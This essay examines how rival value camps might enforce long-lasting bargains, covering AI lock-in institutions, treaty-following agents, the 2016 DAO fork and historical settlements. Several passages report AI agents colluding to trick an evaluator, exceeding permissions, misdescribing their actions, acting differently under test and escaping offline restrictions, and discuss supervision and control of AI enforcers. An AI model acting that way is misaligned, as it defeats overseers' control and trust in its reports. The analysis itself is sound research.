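*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, language models that were already old when the study appeared. Agents with different skills sorted themselves into groups, and the researchers counted an arrangement as stable if no agent said it would prefer another group. With ordinary instructions, 41.8% of arrangements were stable. This rose to 58.4% when the agents had to reason step by step, and to 73.2% when they followed a five-step procedure for comparing groups.

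Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. An agent that gives the same answer each time it compares two groups makes an arrangement more stable, even if it consistently prefers the worse group. This suggests some bargains between AI agents could fail simply because an agent answers the same question differently the second time.

The experiment measured what agents said they would prefer, so it didn't test whether they keep promises. It also looked only for individuals who wanted to switch, not for groups that could gain by leaving together. Stability in this model needn't involve much cooperation either. The researchers give an example with three agents in which each member of a certain pair gets about 0.10, but each agent gets 0.02 if all three work together. By the same formula, each would get about 0.3 alone, so the stable arrangement is for all three to work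 separately.

AI agents have also helped each other at their own expense outside such experiments. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. But these agents shared the goal of tricking an evaluator. Parties to a value bargain have different goals, so each has to trust the others to keep their word even when breaking it would suit them better.

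## Would enforcement by AI lock a bargain in or let it come apart?

Parties that don't trust each other's agents could jointly build one AI system to enforce their bargain. It would need enough power to stop any party from breaking the terms, and it would have to keep enforcing them long after the signatories had died.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The goal could be a compromise between parties who disagree about values. They could design AI systems to serve the agreed terms, then give those systems the military power to enforce them.

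The terms would then be locked in, meaning they would very likely persist for a very long time. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that this is feasible. They accept that almost no one may choose to build an institution they couldn't later change.

### Storing the terms and keeping the enforcer faithful

Written agreements leave gaps. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask its authors about technologies that didn't exist when it was written. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing the terms in the mind of an AI system. The system could question the parties at length about how the terms should apply to difficult cases, and the parties could then save an exact copy of the system.

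Digital storage can preserve that copy almost perfectly. Suppose the parties keep three copies of the file, and each has a 1% chance of developing an error at a given point in the file before the next check. If they go by the majority, the chance of a wrong result at that point is only about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost.

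Keeping the enforcer faithful to the bargain is harder, because it has to learn about a changing world, and learning may change its goals as well as its beliefs. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions that shift with experience, and the same could be true of AI.

The institution could reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state whenever a job didn't require long experience. For jobs that did, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing the work. Many copies with slightly different experiences could also vote on what to do. Voting removes random drift for the same reason that it removes storage errors, but it doesn't help if a shared experience pushes every copy in the same direction.

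Testing has limits too, because an enforcer might behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the answer to a mathematical problem too hard for them. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise the enforcer whenever something like this appeared, and would also use tools that reveal what it is thinking.

Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be easier for a dominant institution, because it could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow, expensive methods. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid, but they admit they can't identify every possible source of drift.

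### Defending the institution

The last step of the argument assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time. It then has to survive disasters and enemies.

Disasters are the smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

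To guard against enemies, the institution could in principle assign one AI system to watch each person. At 2022 prices, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost around $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the paper's historical range, it would be about $400 a year after three decades. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

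They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology. Over billions of years, it might meet an alien civilisation at least as strong as itself. Leaving that possibility aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Dominance is the most demanding condition for a value bargain, because the argument depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers having already agreed to set up the institution. AI could help them keep the bargain, but they would have to reach it without an enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues consider this coordination a much bigger obstacle than the cost. In a very rich world, camp A could pay for stability with little loss, because each extra unit of wealth adds less to its payoff. Camp B values every unit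 equally, so if it also cares about the distant future, it has a strong reason to secure its share of the resources in space.

### Starting with ten years

The parties wouldn't have to secure everything at once. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a government that can keep power for ten years and uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

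Whether the government can stay in power indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per term, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves with each new term, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. A bargain that starts with weak enforcement could become permanent in the same way, before the parties have decided they want it to.

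MacAskill also describes lock-in without a dominant power. Two countries could sign a treaty and design all their military and police AI systems to uphold it, if each could inspect the other's systems. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may be able to keep them indefinitely. That could preserve a division of the galaxies without an enforcer, but it would not enforce a promise about what each side does inside its own territory.

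### A judge with no memory since the signing

When a difficult question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the system the parties had saved at the beginning. This copy would have had no experience since the signing that could have changed its goals. The institution would give it the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

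The briefing could still influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies of the AI, presenting the facts and arguments to each in a different order, and letting them discuss the case. If they still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe but imperfect option and avoid the question in future. It might also ban the kind of philosophy that raises such questions.

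A judge like this prevents drift, but it also decides new questions by the values the parties held when they signed. Suppose the bargain gives every person one vote, and centuries later people can make copies of themselves. The judge has to decide whether each copy gets a vote based on the views of people who may never have considered the question. By then, the parties might have thought it through and agreed on an answer, but their agreement would have no effect unless the terms required the judge to consult them.

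The line between new facts and new values can also be unclear. Suppose the arborist and the baker had agreed to halve their orange before finding out they wanted different parts of it. The judge could treat the discovery as information about what they had always wanted, or it could treat the discovery as a change in their values and cut the orange in half. Finnveden and colleagues say that what counts as drift depends on the goal.

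The parties might ask the judge to apply their original values to the current facts. That is close to Lloyd's rule for keeping earlier contracts and has the same weakness, because the judge would release the winner from the two powers' agreement to share the future. The parties therefore need to say whether the judge should uphold the deal they made or the one they would have made with better information.

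Repeatedly resetting the judge might also be morally wrong. Finnveden and colleagues note that doing this to human minds would be seriously wrong, and that AI systems might matter morally too. They suggest that people could perhaps design minds that the process wouldn't harm.

### Terms that only certain people can change

Firm enforcement can still allow a bargain's terms to change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution's values could depend only on some people's decisions, which would make the institution stable against everything else. They think it could be good to leave a few sources of change open, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

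Camps A and B could instruct their enforcer to accept any change that both approve and to block all others. They could then renegotiate when both would gain, but neither could force the other to accept a smaller share. The enforcer would also protect each camp's right to a say in amendments, even if the other camp grew stronger.

The bargain would then be open to change only as far as the people who could amend it were willing to change it. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. Someone might choose to obey a religious teacher and also choose to keep wanting to obey. If A's members all did this, they would keep their right to amend the bargain but might never use it. A camp could also design its descendants to approve of whatever it had already decided. An enforcer that checked only whether both camps had consented would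 miss both cases, so the parties would have to decide in the bargain's revision clauses whose consent counts.

### Agents that refuse to break an agreement

A weaker kind of enforcement needs no central institution. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for but to refuse to break the law for them. Human agents already have a similar duty. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, they must obey the law even when acting for someone else, so that employers can't profit from harm their agents do on their behalf.

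*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to agreements between states. Each state's AI agents follow that state's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent looks for clauses that its plan might break and considers how they could reasonably apply. If the text is unclear, it can consult other law or the rulings of an agreed tribunal. It then estimates the chance that its plan would breach the treaty, and refuses to carry it out if that chance is higher than the treaty allows.

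Such agents could make promises believable between parties of very unequal strength. A state that expects to fall behind in AI has little reason to trust a stronger state's promise to share the benefits later. If the stronger state's agents would refuse to withhold those benefits, the promise is harder to break. The states might also need fewer intrusive inspections, which have been an obstacle to arms control because they can reveal military secrets.

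Loyal agents without this constraint would make trust harder. They might break a treaty for their state without being ordered to, and other states couldn't easily tell whether the breach had been ordered. Unlike human officials, they wouldn't refuse on grounds of conscience or leak to the press. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate a task to a machine, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did.

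But an agent's refusal doesn't remove its state's motive to cheat. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of orders to break the treaty, and the state can rephrase an order as often as it likes. If the attempts are independent, the state has a 63% chance of getting the agent to obey at least once in a hundred attempts. The state could also use human staff, or agents from a department that the treaty doesn't cover. The other side would therefore have to verify that every relevant agent follows the treaty and that nobody has replaced or retrained it.

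It also matters which text the agents follow. Agents that obey the law in general would obey a new law too, so a majority that could change the law could turn them against a minority. But agents that follow a particular treaty would keep applying it until the parties changed it by the agreed procedure. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them government power.

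### Too weak, too vague or in the wrong hands

An enforcer can fail because it is too weak. Suppose three equal camps each lend it a third of its forces and can take them back at any time. Any two camps can then withdraw two thirds of its forces, and it can't stop them from taking everything. The bargain is no safer than it would be without an enforcer. To make the bargain safer, the enforcer needs forces that no camp can take back, but then the camps have no protection if it turns against them.

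Vague terms cause problems however strong the enforcer is. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions that are harmless when humans take them may be harmful when AI systems take them much faster or on a far larger scale. A law written for humans might permit those actions. In a value bargain, a ban on "cruelty to animals" might leave simulated animals unprotected, and a party that wanted to run the simulations would have an incentive to argue for that reading.

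Training can make language models tell users what they want to hear, so *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents on opposite sides of a treaty could each favour their own state's interpretation. The agents' explanations may not show how they reached that interpretation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but hadn't used it to reach their answers. An agent might also conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it, because it is neither a state nor legally part of one. The parties could prevent that by naming the agents in the text. They could also write much longer and more detailed treaties, since AI agents can read them quickly, but more clauses mean more chances for a contradiction.

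The enforcer may also fall under one side's control. Anyone who can rewrite its code can change the bargain without amending the text. Finnveden and colleagues would give every essential job to faithful AI systems, so that no human official or soldier could help stage a coup. That would remove one way to take control of the enforcer, but it would also make a mistake in the enforcer's original design harder to correct.

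### The DAO, 2016

A dispute over a cryptocurrency shows what can happen when people promise to let code enforce an agreement but can still change the code. No AI was involved. Ethereum is a network of computers that all keep the same record of who owns what and run programs called smart contracts. In spring 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into an investment fund called The DAO. The fund was a smart contract, and its published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words.

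On 17 June 2016, someone used a flaw in that code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The program paid out a withdrawal before it updated the member's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same balance repeatedly. Most people called this theft, but in an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the code was the contract and allowed the withdrawals.

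The program kept the money in a holding account for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Some wanted to let the result stand because the system was meant to prevent anyone from interfering. Others wanted to change Ethereum's software to return the money. In an informal online vote in July, weighted by how much ether each voter held, about 87% favoured returning it. The voters held only about 5.5% of all ether, so the holders of less than 5% of all ether had voted for the change.

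On 20 July 2016, most of the network switched to new software that moved The DAO's ether into an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority continued with the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the money.

Each weakness of an enforcer played a part. The code didn't match what its programmers intended, no single body was strong enough to impose an answer on everyone, and the people who ran the software could change it. The code was enforced only while enough of those people chose to run it, though it had seemed to enforce itself.

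Many people would say the majority used its power well, but the same power would have let it take the savings of an unpopular group. Finnveden and colleagues' enforcer, which doesn't depend on human volunteers, would prevent both uses of power unless its terms provided for such a correction. The minority on Ethereum could also leave easily because anyone can copy a digital record, whereas parties who disagree about how to use a planet can't each keep their own version of it.

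### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make values permanent. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) reviews an earlier book by MacAskill, which argued that AGI could fix a society's values indefinitely because software can be copied and can last forever. Hanson replies that things can last without keeping the same values. Cities and nations survive for centuries while their values change greatly. Software can also last forever, but people keep changing it, and it stops working well as it ages.

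*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year later, has a partial answer. Its argument relies on saved copies and constant checking as well as long life, and no city has ever been able to bring back its founders unchanged to inspect its present government. But Hanson's point about software still has some force. An old program may fail because everything around it has changed, even if its code is intact. A saved copy acting as judge could have the same problem when it has to apply old terms to a world its makers never imagined.

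Hanson also thinks a single power could take over only if one AI system improved itself so suddenly that nobody else could keep up, which he considers unlikely. An enforcer created by agreement wouldn't need such a sudden lead, because the parties would hand over their power voluntarily. But if Hanson is right, they can't expect a dominant power to emerge without an agreement and then enforce their bargain.

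Hanson's strongest objection is to the institutions MacAskill wanted, which would be powerful enough to limit competition between values while humanity spent centuries reflecting. Hanson thinks that any body with that much power could itself lock in the world's values, and probably faster than open competition would. The same problem applies to an enforcer that protects the right to amend a bargain, because it would have to be strong enough to take that right away.

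### What AI systems could be trusted with in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The company had planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Both faults would be serious in an enforcer, because the parties would depend on it to stay within its powers and report honestly on how it used them.

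OpenAI also found that the model was less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company finds it hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. It plans to look for the cause of the problem and continue work on the underlying model. An AI enforcer would face the same trade-off, because a party could evade an enforcer that gave up easily by putting obstacles in its way, while one that never gave up might treat the limits on its own power as another obstacle.

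GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, had similar problems when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An enforcer that reasoned like this could overrule any term of a bargain that it thought unimportant.

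These figures don't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected the situation wasn't real. But Finnveden and colleagues' enforcer would have to stay within its mandate for millions of years, so even a very small failure rate would matter. If it made one important decision a year and had a one-in-a-million chance of overstepping each time, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a million years. Supervision by other systems would have to catch nearly all of those failures.

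Supervision also takes time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training and some other uses of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

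AI systems are better at understanding legal terms than at obeying them. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The arguments received average to superior scores, a few of them nearly perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the writing. *Treaty-Following AI* still describes today's agents as too brittle and unreliable to put its proposal into practice.

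For now, parties could use AI to watch for breaches and suggest rulings, but they would want people to make the decisions and to be able to switch the system off. Those people would have much the same power that Ethereum's users had in 2016, and the parties would have to agree on whom to choose.

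## How should a bargain provide for its own revision?

People who can overrule an enforcer or switch it off can also change the bargain, whether or not the parties meant them to. To limit that power, the parties can specify in advance when the terms may change, who has to agree, and what happens if they can't agree. Several kinds of clause can do this, and each makes one kind of failure less likely and another more likely.

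| Clause | Guards against | Invites |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent terms | Demands to redivide the gains | Outdated terms, and parties who scrap the whole bargain because they can't repair it |
| Expiry date | Terms that outlive their purpose | A fight over everything at once, which favours whoever is strongest that day |
| Scheduled review | Neglect of problems that build up slowly | Manoeuvring before each review |
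| Escape clause | Collapse when the terms become unbearable for one party | False claims of hardship |
| Amendment by supermajority | Seizure by a bare majority | Holdouts who demand a price for their votes |
| A few entrenched terms in a flexible whole | Loss of the most important protections | Mistakes that nobody can correct, and ways round the fixed terms |

### Expiry dates and reviews

Expiry dates and scheduled reviews both make the parties renegotiate, but they differ in what happens if the talks fail. When a bargain expires, none of the old terms remain in force, so camp A could get half the unit in a new bargain once it had become harder to satisfy. At a review, the old terms stand until both camps agree to change them, so A keeps its third. A party that expects to become more demanding or more powerful will therefore prefer an expiry date.

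An expiry date also creates a known last period, which gives both camps a reason to cheat unless they expect to renew the bargain.

Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution, and most other laws, should expire after 19 years (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*). He had estimated from European life expectancies that most of the adults alive at the start would be dead by then, and he didn't think they should bind their successors. Under his rule, a new camp with no seat in the original bargain would wait at most 19 years for one. But the rule would also prevent some useful promises. If A owed B one unit a year for shutting down an industry, B could count on only 19 units, even if A wanted to commit for longer.

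Scheduled reviews help when terms go out of date slowly. Manulak (2022), writing on international institutions, describes how hard it is for many parties to agree on when to act if the reasons for change build up gradually. A fixed date gives them all a time to prepare for, but it also gives them a reason to spend the years before it recruiting members, or to put off investments until they know the new terms.

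### Exits, thresholds and fixed terms

An escape clause lets a party suspend some of its duties in an emergency, while a withdrawal clause lets it leave for good. Either clause can save the rest of the bargain when one party can no longer bear the terms, but a party may also use it just because the terms have become inconvenient.

An exit fee discourages this. It could also make A's promise to pay B one unit a year for a century worth accepting, which it was not if it lapsed whenever A's values changed. Suppose the fee is 55 units, or whatever A still owes if that is less, and A's values have a 5% chance of changing each year. B then expects about 72 units, enough to cover the 70 it loses by shutting down its industry. A could still save up to 45 units by leaving early.

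A supermajority rule keeps a bare majority from rewriting the bargain, and Norway also requires a delay. According to The Local, a news site, members of parliament can propose a constitutional amendment after one general election but can't vote on it until after the next. A temporary majority therefore has to keep its support through an election.

A bargain can also entrench some terms by making them harder to amend than the rest. The amendment clause of the United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to give it up. It also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. The people harmed by this second term had no part in the bargain. Even a good entrenched term may protect less than it seems to, because a camp with a guaranteed vote in one assembly loses most of its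 influence if the other camps move important decisions elsewhere.

### A test for locking or reopening

Some simple arithmetic can help the parties choose between permanent and flexible terms. Let p be the chance that their values change, L the loss from outdated terms if that happens, c the cost of reopening the bargain, b the chance that the talks end in breakdown, and D the damage a breakdown would do. Permanent terms are better when

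p × L < c + b × D.

If permanent terms carry a 30% chance of a loss of 20, their expected loss is 6. Suppose flexible terms avoid that loss, but reopening the bargain causes a loss of 1 and a breakdown would cause a loss of 40. With a 10% risk of breakdown, flexible terms have an expected loss of 1 + 4 = 5, so they are better than permanent terms. With a 15% risk, their expected loss is 1 + 6 = 7, so they are worse. The two options are equal at a 12.5% risk.

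This version assumes that the parties hold talks whether or not anyone's values have changed, as they would at a scheduled review. If they reopened the bargain only after a change, flexibility would be the better choice at any breakdown risk below 47.5%, because they would face that risk only when they had something to fix. But A could then falsely claim that its values had changed to get a larger share.

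The test also leaves out how parties behave when they expect the terms to change. Suppose B could spend 5 on a project that returns 8. If A could claim half the return when the bargain reopens, B would get back only 4, so it wouldn't start the project, and the parties would lose a net gain of 3. In the case with a 10% breakdown risk, the loss from flexibility then rises from 5 to 8, so permanent terms become the better choice.

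The test, however, leaves out the risk that a party breaks permanent terms. If a quarter of all value changes led a party to do so, with the same damage of 40, the expected loss from permanence would rise by 3 to 9. Flexibility would then be better even with a 15% breakdown risk.

The risk that values change and the risk that a review breaks down both accumulate over long periods. If values have a 1% chance of changing each year, they have a 63% chance of changing at least once in a century. If the parties hold a review every ten years and each review has a 10% risk of breakdown, the chance of at least one breakdown in the same century is 65%.

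A more basic difficulty is that the test adds up losses that may fall on different parties. Outdated terms might hurt only A, while a breakdown would hurt mainly B. Each party could then apply the test honestly to its own losses and reach a different answer.

The test is most useful when the parties apply it to each term separately. If they have promised not to attack each other, there may be only a 1% chance that they will regret it, with a loss of 20 if they do. The expected loss is 0.2, which is less than they would lose just by opening talks, so they should lock that term. A ban on a practice that one camp currently finds offensive is much more likely to go out of date. This difference is the main argument for entrenching a few terms and leaving the rest flexible.

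### Tools from contract law

Lawyers have long dealt with agreements whose circumstances change. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report he wrote as a law student, O'Keefe looks for tools that could help agreements made before advanced AI survive its arrival. He argues that the parties may need to agree in advance to be bound, within limits they set at the start, by some decisions that they or others will make later, when they know more.

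The simplest tool is an option, in which one party holds an offer open and the other may accept it later. An option could stop A from holding out for more by pretending that it still minds the practice B gave up. Suppose the original bargain lets A end the ban at any time in return for exactly 0.05 units from B, half of what B gains. If A no longer minds the practice, it gains by ending the ban and can't get more under the option by pretending. If A still minds the practice enough, it keeps the ban. The weakness of options, as O'Keefe points out, is that the parties have to specify in advance exactly what they are offering.

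Courts sometimes release a party from a contract when an event destroys an assumption that both sides relied on. A contractor needn't finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down. But ordinary hardship isn't enough. A shipowner who agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate must still deliver it if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. Treaty law has a similar rule for fundamental changes of circumstances, but O'Keefe quotes a legal scholar who found no case of a state successfully relying on it in court.

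These rules offer little help to a party whose values have changed. Its duties are no harder to perform than before, and the rule in treaty law covers only changes the parties did not foresee. Parties that write a bargain because they expect their values to differ and develop would struggle to claim that they did not foresee such a change.

The parties could write vaguer terms, such as a promise to use "best efforts", and leave the details for later. Courts will enforce a vague promise if they can find a standard to measure it against. One American court upheld a contract that required "due professional skill" in selling books, because the publishing industry had recognised standards. Another refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had no standard for judging those efforts. A promise to revise a value bargain "fairly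 as moral understanding improves" looks more like the renewal promise, since the parties disagree about what would count as an improvement.

A clause can also require the parties to renegotiate towards a stated aim. A 1994 model contract for oil and gas exploration in Qatar requires new talks if changes in the law harm the contractor's finances, with the aim of restoring the contract's "economic equilibrium". But a duty to negotiate doesn't usually oblige the parties to agree. If one party has become much stronger, the other may get worse terms than before. O'Keefe suggests a rule that the stronger party must pay the weaker one heavily if the talks fail. The payment would have to be less attractive to the weaker party than a reasonable agreement, or that party would have a reason to make the talks fail.

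Finally, the parties can let a third party decide. They might appoint an expert for technical questions, keep a panel that follows the project from the beginning, or go to arbitration. An expert can appraise a building, but there may be no neutral expert for a dispute between value systems. Naming a judge in advance is also risky, because that person may die, retire or develop a conflict of interest. A bargain meant to last for centuries therefore needs a rule for choosing the judges' successors.

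### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are the closest thing to a large sample of long bargains. Elkins and colleagues recorded 792 in independent states between 1789 and 2006, which lasted 17 years on average. They estimate that half end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. About 7% last less than two years. The yearly risk of ending is highest around ages 10 and 35, and doesn't fall much until a constitution is nearly 50.

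To find out what helped constitutions survive, the researchers used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how likely an amendment was in a given year. They then compared this with how long the constitution lasted, controlling for wars, coups, wealth, ethnic divisions and other factors. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had an estimated 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder to amend. Giving a court the power to interpret the constitution was associated with about a 43% lower yearly risk of replacement.

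Leaders who find a constitution in their way can either change it by its own rules or get rid of it, and more of them get rid of it when amendment is too hard. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton use the same reasoning to explain why Norway's constitution has survived since 1814. The United States Constitution is an exception, because it is hard to amend but has lasted since 1789. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 even though she was still smoking at 118.

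This is the best evidence that permanent terms can shorten a bargain's life, but the amendment rules weren't assigned at random. Countries whose groups already trusted each other may have been more willing to make their constitutions easy to amend, and those constitutions might have lasted anyway.

A constitution can also survive while a bargain inside it doesn't. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run for re-election. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela replaced their countries' constitutions and extended presidential terms. In the data, the first three constitutions are counted as surviving and the other two as ended, but a group that had agreed to any of the five because of its limits on the president would have lost that protection either way. Mexico's one-term limit, by contrast, has been in force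 since 1917.

Amending a constitution usually preserves much more of it than replacing it does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features before and after each change. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.98 for years with amendments and 0.53 for replacements. Parties to a flexible bargain may lose the term they cared about most, but are likely to keep most of the others.

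Frequent change can make rules harder to enforce, which these numbers don't measure. No outside power makes a government obey its constitution, so citizens and officials have to resist violations together. They can do this only if they agree on what counts as a violation, and they need time to learn the rules. A bargain without an independent enforcer has the same problem if its terms change so often that nobody is sure what they are.

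### What states put in treaties

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that the typical one has a finite duration. More than 80% of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. The average agreement also lets a state withdraw but has no escape clause for temporary emergencies.

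An earlier working paper with the same title explains how Koremenos (2009) collected the data. At least two trained people read each agreement and answered more than 500 questions about its design. A separate group judged what problem the states were trying to solve, so that the clauses wouldn't influence them. Of the 145 agreements in the sample at that time, 66% dealt with uncertainty about how the world would turn out, including 80% of economic agreements and 48% of environmental ones. This gap fits the difference in end dates.

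In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos had already tested this connection on agreements from the same project. States were more likely to set an end date when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less likely when doing so was costly. One reason, which she modelled in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), is that states signing an agreement may not know who will gain most from it. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also significantly affect how long states choose to bind themselves.

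Some agreements handle uncertainty by leaving details to a standing body. In 1974, Denmark and Sweden agreed to limit pollution in the Sound, the strait between them, before they knew which parts were most vulnerable. They set up a joint commission to identify the areas that needed stricter rules.

The treaty data show that experienced negotiators often choose not to make permanent promises, even though these might seem more believable. They don't show that treaties with end dates last longer or work better. The uncertainty was mainly about facts, such as how much pollution the Sound could absorb, and Denmark and Sweden didn't have to plan for the possibility that one of them would stop caring about clean water.

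### Three settlements between rival values

In April 1598, Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes to end more than thirty years of war between Catholics and Protestants. Catholicism remained the official religion, and Protestants had to pay tithes to the Catholic Church. In return, they could worship in specified places, hold public office and bring lawsuits before special courts that included Protestant judges. Henry declared the edict perpetual and irrevocable. But the strongholds that Protestants could use to defend their rights were held under separate royal warrants, which lasted only eight years at first and then needed renewal. The warrants covered more than a hundred strongholds, many with garrisons paid by the crown.

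The crown renewed the warrants until Protestant revolts broke out in the 1620s. Louis XIII captured La Rochelle, the most important Protestant stronghold, in 1628. The next year he took away the remaining strongholds but let Protestants keep the right to worship. Louis XIV later closed Protestant churches and, from 1681, lodged soldiers in Protestant homes to force conversions. In October 1685 he revoked the edict, claiming that most Protestants had converted and no longer needed it. Roughly 200,000 Protestants fled the country.

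The Edict of Nantes lasted 87 years, including 56 after Protestants lost their strongholds, so the bargain didn't end as soon as one side could break it. But it was closer to Rawls's truce than to his overlapping consensus, because many Catholics never accepted toleration as right. Its revocation also shows how a party can misuse a rule about changed circumstances. Louis XIV claimed the edict was no longer needed because most Protestants had converted, but he had brought about many of those conversions himself. Modern treaty law doesn't let a state rely on a change that resulted from its own breach, and a value bargain with an escape clause would need a similar rule.

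The Missouri Compromise of 1820 divided US territory between supporters and opponents of slavery. Congress allowed Missouri to join as a slave state and Maine as a free one, which kept the number of each equal. It also banned slavery "forever" north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the land bought from France in 1803. The ban was an ordinary law, so a simple majority in Congress could repeal it with the president's approval. The main political safeguard was the balance in the Senate, where each side could block the other as long as its members voted together.

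That safeguard weakened as the country grew. The United States took new land from Mexico that the compromise didn't cover, and California joined as a free state in 1850 without a slave state to balance it. Meanwhile, many southern politicians who had once called slavery a necessary evil came to defend it as good, and more northerners opposed its spread. In 1854, southern members of Congress and some northern Democrats passed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, which repealed the ban and let settlers decide whether to allow slavery. Supporters and opponents of slavery then fought each other in Kansas, and civil war followed in 1861.

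The "forever" in the Missouri Compromise lasted only 34 years because the procedure for changing the law gave it no special protection. But a better amendment rule wouldn't have made this a good bargain, because the bargain settled where some people could enslave others, and enslaved people had no say in it. A compromise that was harder to change might have protected slavery for longer where it was allowed.

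Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 was an unwritten agreement between the country's Christian president and its Sunni Muslim prime minister. Christian leaders gave up French protection, and Muslim leaders gave up the goal of union with Syria or a larger Arab state. By convention, the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five for Muslims, a ratio that reflected the 1932 census.

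Lebanon's National Pact had no written text or independent enforcer, so each community's main guarantee was its hold on its own offices. The pact also had no procedure for updating each community's share of offices and seats. Muslims came to outnumber Christians, but the state never held another full census, which would have undermined the Christian claim to a majority of seats. The unequal shares were only one cause of the civil war that broke out in 1975, along with armed Palestinian groups and intervention by Syria and Israel.

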